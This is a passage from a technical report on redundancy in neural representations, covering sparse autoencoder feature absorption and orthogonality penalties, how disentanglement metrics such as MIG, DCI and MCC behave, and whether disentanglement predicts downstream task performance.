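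Redundancy here usually means that two decoder directions have high cosine similarity, so they point nearly the same way. This differs from statistical dependence, since two latents with the same direction might never be active together.

Some overlap is unavoidable when an SAE has more latents than the model has dimensions, because that many directions can't all be perpendicular. The language model Gemma-2-2B represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 2,304 numbers per layer, while many of its SAEs have 65,536 latents. A bound in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) implies that the squared cosines between pairs of these directions must average at least 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.02. Latents in trained SAEs overlap much more than this.

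One reason is that a sparsity constraint can favour combining two directions in one latent. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S", a perpendicular one represents the word "short", and the token "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. This lowers the penalty if the SAE penalises total activation, and uses one fewer latent if the SAE limits the number of active latents.

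The "starts with S" latent then stays inactive for "short", which makes it misleading to interpret. This is called feature absorption. The combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with S" direction, so the sparser solution has more overlap but reconstructs equally well. This exact match requires the two features to appear in fixed proportions, since each latent has only one direction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found feature absorption in small simulations with known features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give a more general argument and propose a penalty that compares how similar latents behave across a batch, because the usual sparsity terms are computed on one input at a time.

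Latents can also have similar decoder directions but respond to different contexts, which Zhang and Wang (2026) call feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In one SAE, they found a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the two latents were active together only seven times, although one was active 316 times in total and the other 57. Adding either direction to the model's activations had similar effects on its output. A measure based on correlated activity would hardly detect this pair.

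I'm not sure this pair is entirely redundant, because the difference between "the" and "whose" is information about the text. The pair is redundant in its effect on the output, but less so as a description of the input.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The quarter of latents with the largest average share of activation typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (cosine above 0.7) as the average active latent. Sharding seems to explain only part of the overlap. In a broader set of similar pairs, about 22% were active at largely separate positions, and in about 15% one latent was active mostly where the other was also active.

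### What orthogonality penalties cost

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises overlap between latents directly. At each training step, it divides the latents into random groups, finds the latent most similar to each one within its group, and penalises the square of the pair's cosine similarity. Comparing latents only within groups keeps the computation manageable.

The table compares four kinds of SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 latents active per token. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents, and OrtSAE adds its penalty to that design. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, so that the smaller sets learn broad features.

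| SAE | Explained variance | Mean cosine to nearest latent | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

BatchTopK has the best reconstruction but the second-highest overlap. Adding the penalty reduced the mean cosine by about two thirds but made reconstruction slightly worse, lowering explained variance by 0.007. Explained variance fell by the same amount on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma, the penalty also more than halved absorption.

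Pairwise cosines, like pairwise correlations, can miss redundancy among larger groups. For example, an equal mixture of nine perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.33 with each. To catch such cases, *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions and penalises directions that the second SAE can rebuild from a few parts.

Miller and colleagues trained SAEs with several strengths of orthogonality penalty, which reduces overlap between latents. They inserted each SAE into Gemma-2-2B so that all information passed through it, then fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't differ significantly between penalty strengths. This is consistent with the invertible-mixing argument, since the layers after the SAE could adjust to its output.

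They did find a benefit for editing. In one example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" changed the character in a problem to Aquaman without changing the arithmetic. Their theory bounds the side effects of such edits by a quantity that shrinks as the average squared cosine falls. It assumes that the model reads each feature by taking an inner product with its direction, and so can't correct for overlap between directions.

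### Does better SAE reconstruction mean more useful latents?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including reconstruction, how well single latents identify known concepts, and how well edits change one fact without changing others. The balance between sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual sparsity range they did best on five of the eight measures.

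Larger SAEs showed a similar conflict. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction, but it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues also describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active per input. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would explain nothing about the model.

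Some of the practical tests are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against two of them. One is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on the other test, targeted probe perturbation, tended to fall as training progressed.

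This weakens the evidence that OrtSAE is more useful. Its SCR advantage over BatchTopK on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.014, but Chanin found that scores on another Gemma SAE had to differ by at least 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise. Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE's results were close to BatchTopK's on tests that Chanin found more dependable, such as probing for concepts with a few latents. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, so the evidence that OrtSAE reduces absorption is unaffected. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger because they also did well on probing and factual editing.

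Synthetic data can show directly whether an SAE has learned the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, whose encoding is more expressive, improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. But improving reconstruction can sometimes help. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that fine-tuning ReLU-based SAEs for fidelity substantially improved probing and factual editing, although results for other designs and measures were mixed.

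### When the three come apart

A model can reconstruct images well yet leave out what a task needs if the error measure gives that information little weight. For example, a nine-pixel ball takes up 0.2% of a 64 × 64 game image. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out the ball adds at most about 0.002 to the mean squared error, but makes it impossible to predict where the ball will go. Removing redundancy could free a channel for the ball, but the reconstruction loss only weakly favours using it that way.

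How much redundancy matters depends on how the channels are used. A decoder or probe trained on all of them can usually compensate for linear overlap if precision is high and there are enough distinct channels. Overlap may still matter to someone who inspects or edits one latent at a time, even when reconstruction is excellent, because they can't compensate for it in this way.

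## What do disentanglement metrics measure, and how does redundancy relate to them?

Someone who inspects or edits one latent channel at a time needs to know what that channel represents. Redundancy measures can't tell them, but disentanglement metrics can help, because they use known factors of the data. The two kinds of score can disagree completely: channels can be independent while each one mixes every factor, or strongly dependent while each one matches a single factor. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

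### How the main metrics work

Most metrics target one or more of these properties:

- Modularity: each channel carries information about at most one factor.
- Completeness: a single channel carries each factor.
- Informativeness: the whole representation is enough to predict the factors.

All the metrics described here need the true factor values for many inputs, or a simulator that can produce inputs with chosen factors. Carbonneau and colleagues found very few metrics that need neither.

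The β-VAE score takes its name from the training method it came with. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compute it as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as colour, and a value for it, such as red.
2. Draw 64 pairs of inputs that all have this value, and let the other factors vary.
3. Take the absolute difference within each pair, channel by channel, and average over the 64 pairs.
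4. Repeat this 10,000 times and train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor was fixed. The score is its accuracy on 5,000 new cases.

If a channel carries only colour, its average difference is zero whenever colour is fixed, so the classifier can recognise those cases.

The FactorVAE score also holds one factor fixed, but uses a single batch of 64 inputs. It divides each channel's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset, and records which channel has the smallest ratio. After many batches, it assigns each channel the factor that was most often fixed when that channel had the smallest ratio. The score is the share of new batches for which this assignment correctly identifies the fixed factor.

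The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information the most informative channel carries about a factor than the second most informative channel does. It divides this difference by the factor's entropy and averages the results over factors. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) uses the same kind of gap, but between prediction scores. For a continuous factor, the prediction score can be R², the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression on one channel explains. If a second channel matches the best one on either measure, the gap for that factor is zero.

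DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which it reports separately. It trains a probe to predict every factor from all the channels, and extracts a table of how important each channel was for each factor. For a single channel,

disentanglement = 1 − (entropy of its importance shares across factors) / ln(number of factors)

If the two factors are colour and shape, a channel that is three times as important for colour as for shape has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and its disentanglement is 0.19. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares across channels, but divides by the logarithm of the number of channels instead of factors. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy. DCI uses "disentanglement" to mean modularity, so "DCI disentanglement" below refers only to that score, not to all three.

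The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between channels and factors under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. Researchers use it mostly to check whether an encoder has recovered the true factors up to their order and scale. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and related topics, of which 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

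| Metric | What it examines | Property it targets |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | How channels vary when one factor is fixed | Modularity |
| MIG | The two most informative channels for each factor | Completeness |
| SAP | The two best single-channel predictors of each factor | Completeness and, in part, informativeness |
| DCI | The importance of every channel for every factor | All three, separately |
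| MCC | The best one-to-one pairing | A matching channel for each factor |

### Three simple representations

Three small examples show how these metrics relate to redundancy. All the factors are Gaussian with variance 1.

- Rotated: a and b are independent, and the two channels are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which is a rotation by 45 degrees.
- Correlated: a and b have a correlation of 0.6, and the two channels are a and b themselves.
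- Copied: a and b are independent, and the four channels are a, a, b and b.

For DCI, the table assumes a linear probe that divides importance equally between identical channels.

| Score | Rotated | Correlated | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared correlation between channels | 0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Total correlation (nats) | 0 | 0.223 | Infinite |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
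| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 0 | Below 1 | 0 |
| SAP | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 50% (chance) | 100% | 100% |

Low redundancy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for disentanglement. The rotated channels have no redundancy and no modularity, and the other two representations are redundant but perfectly modular.

In the rotated example, each channel has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so it carries ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats about each. The two channels are equally informative about a, so the gap that MIG and SAP measure is zero. They are also equally important for predicting a, so DCI disentanglement and completeness are zero. The factors are still fully recoverable. For example, adding the channels and dividing by √2 gives a. The FactorVAE score is at chance because both channels vary equally with b when a is fixed, and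 equally with a when b is fixed.

If the rotation had been 40 degrees instead of 45, the FactorVAE score would have been 100%, while DCI disentanglement would have been 0.006. Fixing a would leave slightly less variance in the first channel than in the second, and the FactorVAE vote depends only on which channel has less. Carbonneau and colleagues found a similar problem with the β-VAE score. They built eight channels that each mixed two neighbouring factors, and the score was a perfect 1 even when each channel weighted its two factors equally.

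It is debatable whether a rotation should count as a failure. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a rotated representation still keeps the factors independent, and that a good metric would find the right axes before scoring. This makes sense for an unpenalised linear probe, which makes the same predictions with or without the rotation. But in a rotated representation, a person who adjusts one channel to change only factor a will also change b.

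### Why the channels alone can't reveal a rotation

The rotated example is one case of a general theorem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many reversible functions make every output depend on every factor without changing the joint distribution.

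Rotation is such a function for Gaussian factors. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have values of 0.5 and 0.84. These correspond to Gaussian values of about 0 and 1, which a 45-degree rotation turns into −0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.24 and 0.76. If the second factor drops to 0.5, both outputs become 0.5, so changing one factor has changed both channels. Over the whole dataset, the outputs are still independent and evenly spread.

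A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from the mixed factors as from the originals. An unsupervised method has only the images, so it can't determine which set is true. Whatever it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

The same reasoning applies to every redundancy measure in this report. Correlation, total correlation, distance correlation and effective rank depend only on the joint distribution of the channels. That distribution is identical for the true factors and the mixed ones, so these scores would not differ between them, however much unlabelled data were available.

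Locatello and colleagues note that researchers working on independent component analysis (ICA) already knew of this problem. ICA tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, and it can do so if the mixing is linear and the sources aren't Gaussian. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that recovery generally fails when the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues' theorem also shows that the alternative solutions can be completely entangled with the true one.

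A method can still succeed in practice, because the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that the method happens to favour. Such built-in preferences are called inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues conclude that both the method and the dataset need them.

### More than 12,000 models

To test how well the biases of existing methods work, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models. They used six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and seven datasets of small images with known factors, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. Every model had ten channels and the same convolutional architecture. The longer 2020 version adds an eighth dataset, of robot arm photographs, for a total of 14,400 models.

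Most of these methods penalise dependence only among the sampled channel values, so the means can still be redundant. To check, Locatello and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 samples and another to 10,000 means, then calculated the total correlation of each. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples but substantially raised that of the means. The total correlation of FactorVAE's means also rose, but less. The clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariances between the means directly and kept their total correlation low.

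One possible reason is that a strong penalty leads the encoder to stop using some channels. Suppose an unused channel's mean is always 0.01 times that of a working channel, and sampling adds noise with variance 1. The noise obscures this relationship, so the total correlation of the samples is close to zero. The total correlation of the means is infinite, because one mean is an exact multiple of the other and total correlation does not depend on scale. In that case, a high total correlation among the means would be weak evidence about the channels the decoder relies on.

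Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a redundancy score could pick out disentangled models. They compared the disentanglement metrics with four scores that need no labels, including reconstruction error and the total correlation of the samples. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and the total correlation of the means did no better.

The training method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A useful label-free score would therefore have to distinguish good runs from bad ones even when their settings are identical, and none of the scores tested could.

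### Correlated factors

In the correlated example, as with fruit type and colour earlier, the redundancy comes from the data. SAP and MIG penalise it, but MCC and DCI disentanglement remain at 1. SAP falls to 0.64 because the channel for b can explain 36% of the variance in a, and MIG falls for the same reason. If the factors were binary and matched in 80% of inputs, which is also a correlation of 0.6, a perfect encoder would have a MIG of 0.72.

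The DCI result depends on the probe. Joshi and colleagues made one factor the cube of another and encoded each in its own channel. Either channel then determines both factors, so a probe made of decision trees can spread importance across both channels. DCI disentanglement dropped below 1, and more data did not remove the drop.

Removing the correlation between channels generally weakens their alignment with the factors. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) analyse linear transformations that aim to align each channel with one known factor. They prove that alignment is strongest when the channels' correlations are unrestricted. It is generally weaker when the channels must be uncorrelated, and weakest when each channel must be uncorrelated with every factor except its own.

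For the pair with a correlation of 0.6, the average correlation between a channel and its factor is 1 with no restriction, 0.95 with uncorrelated channels and 0.80 with the strictest rule. Here is what happens to the metrics when we decorrelate the channels while keeping them as close as possible to their factors:

| Score | Original channels | Decorrelated channels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between channels | 0.6 | 0 |
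| MCC | 1 | 0.95 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.19 |
| SAP | 0.64 | 0.80 |

DCI disentanglement falls sharply because each channel is now a mixture of both factors, with one weighted three times as heavily as the other. SAP improves because each channel now explains only 10% of the variance in the other factor. Łazęcka and Szczurek found the same conflict in simulations, where DCI disentanglement and completeness fell and SAP rose as they made the channels more independent. Someone tuning an encoder could therefore conclude that removing redundancy improves disentanglement if they used SAP, or worsens it if they used DCI.

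### Copied factors

Only completeness and related metrics penalise the duplicate channels in the copied example. Each factor is spread over two of four channels, which gives a DCI completeness of 1 − ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. MIG and SAP fall to zero because the two highest-scoring channels for each factor are identical.

Carbonneau and colleagues ran this test with eight channels. With a random forest as the probe, DCI completeness was 0.7 when the channels held two copies of each of four factors, and 0.4 when they held four copies of each of two factors. MIG was 0 in both cases, so it didn't distinguish two copies from four.

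With the lasso as the probe instead, DCI completeness was a perfect 1 in both tests. The lasso is a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, so it needs only one copy of each factor and discards the rest, and the metric doesn't detect the redundancy. Using DCI completeness as evidence about redundancy therefore requires checking which probe produced the score.

Duplicate channels may not be a fault. Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important than completeness in practice, because factors such as colour or a speaker's identity need several channels. They also cite the argument that allowing redundancy makes optimisation easier because there are more equivalent solutions.

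### How much do the metrics agree?

In the 2019 study, all the metrics except the Modularity score were correlated with each other, strongly on three of the seven datasets and mildly on the rest. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed closely, which is unsurprising because both are computed by fixing a factor. MIG and DCI disentanglement also agreed closely, although MIG is meant to measure completeness and DCI disentanglement is meant to measure modularity.

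Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that the relationship between modularity and completeness depends on the number of channels. If there are as many channels as factors and every factor is represented, perfect modularity leaves one channel for each factor, so completeness must be perfect too. The relationship weakens as channels are added, and large encoders have far more channels than there are named factors.

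Two metrics that agree on average can still select different models. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of penalty strength and width on each of two datasets, and ranked the models with every metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly and sometimes ran in opposite directions, even for metrics designed to measure the same property.

Locatello and colleagues measured how much this disagreement matters in practice. They chose the settings that scored best with one random seed, then compared a model using those settings and a new seed with a randomly chosen model. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time when they used the same metric and dataset, but only 62.6% of the time with a different metric on the same dataset. When both the metric and the dataset were different, it did so 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

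Some disagreements come from how a metric matches channels to factors. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that most metrics let one channel represent several factors. In their example, one channel predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and a second is pure noise. If the second channel learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the representation moves closer to having one channel per factor, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 because the gap between the two channels narrows for shape.

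Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, say that it remains unclear what the existing metrics quantify. They start by defining the properties to be measured. With one code per factor, an encoder is modular if each code is a function of its corresponding factor alone. It is informative if no two combinations of factors get the same representation. They then turn each definition into a score by replacing "equal" with a distance and "for all" with an operation such as a sum or maximum.

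Their definition of modularity does not depend on correlation between the factors, so the correlated example satisfies it perfectly. However, the definition covers every combination of factors, and if the data contain no yellow strawberries, nobody can check how the encoder would represent one.

### Testing the metrics on encoders with known answers

Disentanglement metrics are hard to judge on trained encoders because nobody knows how disentangled those encoders are. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing representations directly from known factors. They looked for false positives, where an entangled or empty representation scores well, and false negatives, where a good one scores badly.

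They found that MCC is misleading when factors are correlated. Suppose the two channels are a + 0.5b and 0.5a + b. The mixing is always the same, but its scores depend on the correlation between a and b:

| Correlation between factors | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.956 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.08 |

As the factors a and b become more correlated, any mixture of them correlates strongly with both, so even completely redundant channels can have a high MCC. For example, if both channels are a + b, the encoder has lost the difference between the factors, but MCC is still 0.97 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9.

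Joshi and colleagues also criticise DCI disentanglement because, in these tests, even moderate mixing lowered it almost to zero, making it hard to distinguish from the score of a useless encoder. Reporting DCI informativeness as well would help distinguish the two cases, since the mixed channels still determine both factors.

Small samples can also inflate MCC. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were equal numbers of channels and factors and twice as many samples. MCC uses the best pairing of channels with factors, which favours the largest chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate the resulting score as roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m channels and n samples, and warn against using MCC when m/n is above about 0.1.

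The paper's own formula doesn't support a fixed ratio of channels to samples. The estimate listed beside 0.83 is 0.48, which corresponds to 10 channels and 20 samples. At the same ratio, 1,000 channels and 2,000 samples give an estimate of only 0.08. The 0.83 is also hard to explain, because ten random channels and ten factors should have an MCC of about 0.4 with 20 samples. The general warning still holds, as does the advice to score a same-sized random encoder as a baseline. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise.

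Spare channels can also inflate scores. With five factors and linearly mixed channels, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of channels increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. One likely reason is that some mixtures come close to a single factor by chance, and the probe can use those. The best match for a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it among eight random mixtures of five factors, and about 0.90 among 50. Most channels are as entangled as before, but the average gives them little weight.

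Fifty linear mixtures of five factors are highly redundant, since any five of them normally determine the other 45. Across these encoders, redundancy and DCI disentanglement would rise together, even though the extra channels add no information and the factors are no less mixed.

Several metrics also fail to detect missing factors. When Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten independent factors, MCC was still 1 because it includes only the pairs that can be formed. They prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness also approach 1 if a factor that can't be predicted receives almost no importance. Some software rescales each factor's importances to sum to 1, so a missing factor still affects the score. DCI informativeness falls with or without this rescaling.

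### Redundancy that involves several factors

The factors themselves can be redundant. Joshi and colleagues give the example of recording the current, resistance and voltage of an electrical circuit. Voltage is current times resistance, so an encoder that stores only the first two loses no information. An ideal metric would penalise an encoder for dropping a factor only when the others don't determine it.

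When one factor was the cube of another, leaving it out did no harm, and R² and DCI disentanglement correctly did not fall. When a factor depended on two others jointly, leaving it out was also harmless, but both scores fell as though information had been lost. MCC stayed at 1, but it does so whichever factors are missing, so none of the metrics could distinguish this harmless omission from a real loss of information. For R² and DCI, this is partly a limitation of the probes. A probe that could learn to multiply would predict the missing factor from the two stored channels, but the nonlinear probe in these tests did not learn the relationship.

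Mahon and colleagues point out that metrics examining one channel at a time, such as MIG and SAP, can't detect when a factor is the exclusive-or of two channels, because neither channel alone carries any information about the factor. Similarly, pairwise correlations can't detect an exclusive-or among channels.

They propose a test called neuron knockout, which pairs each factor with its own channel. It trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all the channels, then trains another without the paired channel. The score is the drop in accuracy, so it is low if the remaining channels hold the factor in any form the network can learn. Neuron knockout therefore also tests for redundancy. In the copied example, the score would be zero because a second copy always remains.

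### Metrics for dependent factors

In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) argue that the usual definition of modularity can't work when factors depend on each other. If most banana-shaped fruits are yellow, a channel that encodes shape perfectly must carry information about colour. They ask instead whether the channel carries any further information about colour once the shape is known.

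This leads to two scores, each between 0 and 1:

minimality = (information the channel has about the factor) / (information it has about the input)

sufficiency = (information the channel has about the factor) / (information the input has about the factor)

Minimality is 1 if the channel carries nothing beyond its factor, so information about other factors or background details lowers it. Sufficiency is 1 if the channel alone carries everything the input reveals about the factor. The overall minimality score is the average of each channel's highest minimality across factors, and the overall sufficiency score is the average of each factor's highest sufficiency across channels. Both scores still require labelled factors.

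Minimality and sufficiency are both 1 for the correlated example, so redundancy that comes from the data no longer lowers the encoder's scores. They are also both 1 for the copied example, because a duplicate channel adds no unrelated information and leaves the original channel intact. These scores therefore can't replace a redundancy measure for finding duplicates.

Continuous channels have to be sorted into bins first, and the bin width can affect the scores. For the rotated example, minimality is about 0.15 with bins 0.4 standard deviations wide and approaches zero as the bins narrow. But in a test with four factors of five classes each, Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins made little difference. In the same test, only minimality and sufficiency reached 1 for every perfectly disentangled representation, however strongly the factors depended on each other.

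They also trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets. Minimality correlated strongly and positively with the interventional robustness score, which measures how little a channel changes when someone alters factors other than its own. Most of the other metrics had weak or negative correlations with minimality.

When an encoder mixes correlated factors, Almudévar and Ortega hold that a metric's score should rise as the factors become more dependent, because a channel that mixes shape with colour then carries little information beyond shape alone. Joshi and colleagues treat the same rise in MCC as an error, because the encoder hasn't changed. The first view is reasonable if new data will have the same correlations. But if the new data might include exceptions, such as a yellow strawberry, the mixing matters again, and a score that rose with the correlation would have hidden it.

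## Do disentanglement scores predict performance on later tasks?

Encoders with high disentanglement scores often do better on later tasks, but the main reason seems to be that they also make the factors easier to read. When researchers compare encoders that are equally informative, little of the advantage remains. The evidence on new combinations of factors is mixed, and a theory from 2026 points to a property that the usual scores don't measure. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

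### Predicting the factors themselves

The simplest later task is to predict the factors from the channels. In a 2019 study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues did this with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The dSprites dataset, one of several they used, has images of a single shape that varies in form, size, rotation and position. On dSprites and its variants, every disentanglement score except Modularity tended to rise with accuracy. The association was weaker on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated scenes with one coloured object, and weak or absent on the other datasets.

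Locatello and colleagues warned that some of the scores may partly measure informativeness. An encoder that has lost information about a factor can't have a channel for it, so it may do badly on both the score and the task.

They also tested the claim that disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples a task needs. For each encoder, they divided the average accuracy with 100 examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. But a poor encoder can have a higher ratio than a good one. An encoder that gives 60% accuracy with either number of examples has a ratio of 1, while one that goes from 80% to 95% has a ratio of 0.84. The result is evidence against a large and consistent benefit, but it doesn't rule out better accuracy from few examples.

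The study did not test whether lower total correlation improves accuracy on later tasks, only whether it goes with higher disentanglement scores.

### Visual puzzles

Later in 2019, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues) reported a more favourable result on a harder task, solving puzzles like those in human IQ tests. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver must choose which of six images completes the pattern. In every row, between one and three factors keep the same value. For example, the objects in a row might all have the same colour but differ in shape and size.

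They trained 360 encoders with variants of the VAE and froze them. For each encoder they then trained ten Wild Relation Networks (WReNs), which compare the images in a puzzle two at a time, for a total of 3,600 reasoning models. Every training step used 32 new puzzles.

For the first 20,000 steps, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy. DCI disentanglement correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of these correlations was strong, and reconstruction error had become a much better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that disentangled representations let a network learn from fewer examples, though even 20,000 steps cover 640,000 puzzles.

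The puzzles suit disentangled channels unusually well. If colour has its own channel, a network can check whether colour stays constant by comparing one number across images. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest that this is why the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores predicted performance best, as both measure what happens to the channels when one factor is fixed.

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of encoders. They trained 360 VAEs designed for disentanglement and 360 encoders with BYOL, the self-supervised method described earlier that has no redundancy term. They then trained five WReNs and five transformers on each encoder's output, for 7,200 reasoning models in total. They measured informativeness as the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the factors from all the channels.

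The best BYOL encoders did at least as well as the best VAEs. With WReNs, the BYOL encoders reached 87.1% against the VAEs' 84.8% on the 3dshapes puzzles, and 72.2% against 68.7% on the dSprites puzzles. Yet the BYOL encoders were far less disentangled according to MED, a score similar to DCI that also works with many channels. On 3dshapes, the best BYOL encoder had a MED of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the best VAE.

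The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and WReN accuracy on the 3dshapes puzzles.

| Score | VAEs, 1,000 steps | VAEs, 10,000 steps | BYOL, 1,000 steps | BYOL, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| β-VAE score | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| SAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.70 | −0.42 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.59 | −0.39 |
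| MED | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

Informativeness was the best predictor in every column. Several disentanglement scores correlated positively with accuracy among the VAEs, but most of the correlations were negative among the BYOL encoders. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores varied little among the BYOL encoders, so their correlations there are less meaningful.

Nai and colleagues then asked whether disentanglement helps when informativeness is held roughly constant. They adjusted each VAE's disentanglement score by subtracting the average score of the five VAEs closest to it in informativeness. After 1,000 steps, accuracy still had a correlation of 0.26 with the adjusted FactorVAE score and 0.28 with the adjusted MIG. By 10,000 steps, these correlations had fallen to 0.10 and −0.09.

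A standard partial correlation calculated from the reported figures is consistent with this. For the FactorVAE score, it is 0.30 after 1,000 steps and 0.03 after 10,000. Disentanglement may therefore speed up the earliest stage of learning, as van Steenkiste and colleagues claimed, but the benefit is modest and soon disappears.

Adjusting for informativeness, measured by a linear classifier's accuracy, can hide a real benefit of disentanglement. If a VAE method undoes some nonlinear mixing of the factors, that accuracy will rise, and the adjustment will hide the method's contribution. Giving each factor its own channel can't in itself raise the accuracy, because rotating the channels doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised linear classifier.

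### New combinations and shifted data

Researchers also hoped that disentanglement would help models handle new combinations of familiar factors, such as a yellow circle after training on yellow squares and blue circles.

A combination of factors, such as a yellow circle, can be new to the encoder, to the probe, or to both. If it is new only to the probe, the encoder may already represent the image correctly, and the layout of the channels determines whether the probe can use that representation. If it is also new to the encoder, the encoder may not give the yellow circle the correct values in the colour and shape channels. We can't tell whether this will happen from a disentanglement score computed on familiar images.

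Early studies mostly tested combinations of factors that were new to the encoder. According to Mahon and colleagues, *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero and colleagues, 2021) withheld some combinations from VAEs and measured how well the decoder reconstructed them. The models almost always failed, however disentangled they were. Mahon and colleagues object that the decoder may be responsible for a failed reconstruction, and that a successful one doesn't show that the encoder has separated the factors. Schott and colleagues (2022) trained on a random 70% of all combinations and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*.

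Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested the encoder without its decoder:

1. Train an encoder without labels on 10% of the combinations in a dataset.
2. Freeze it and fit a simple probe, usually linear, on a small number of labelled images from the same 10%.
3. Test the probe on the other 90% of combinations.

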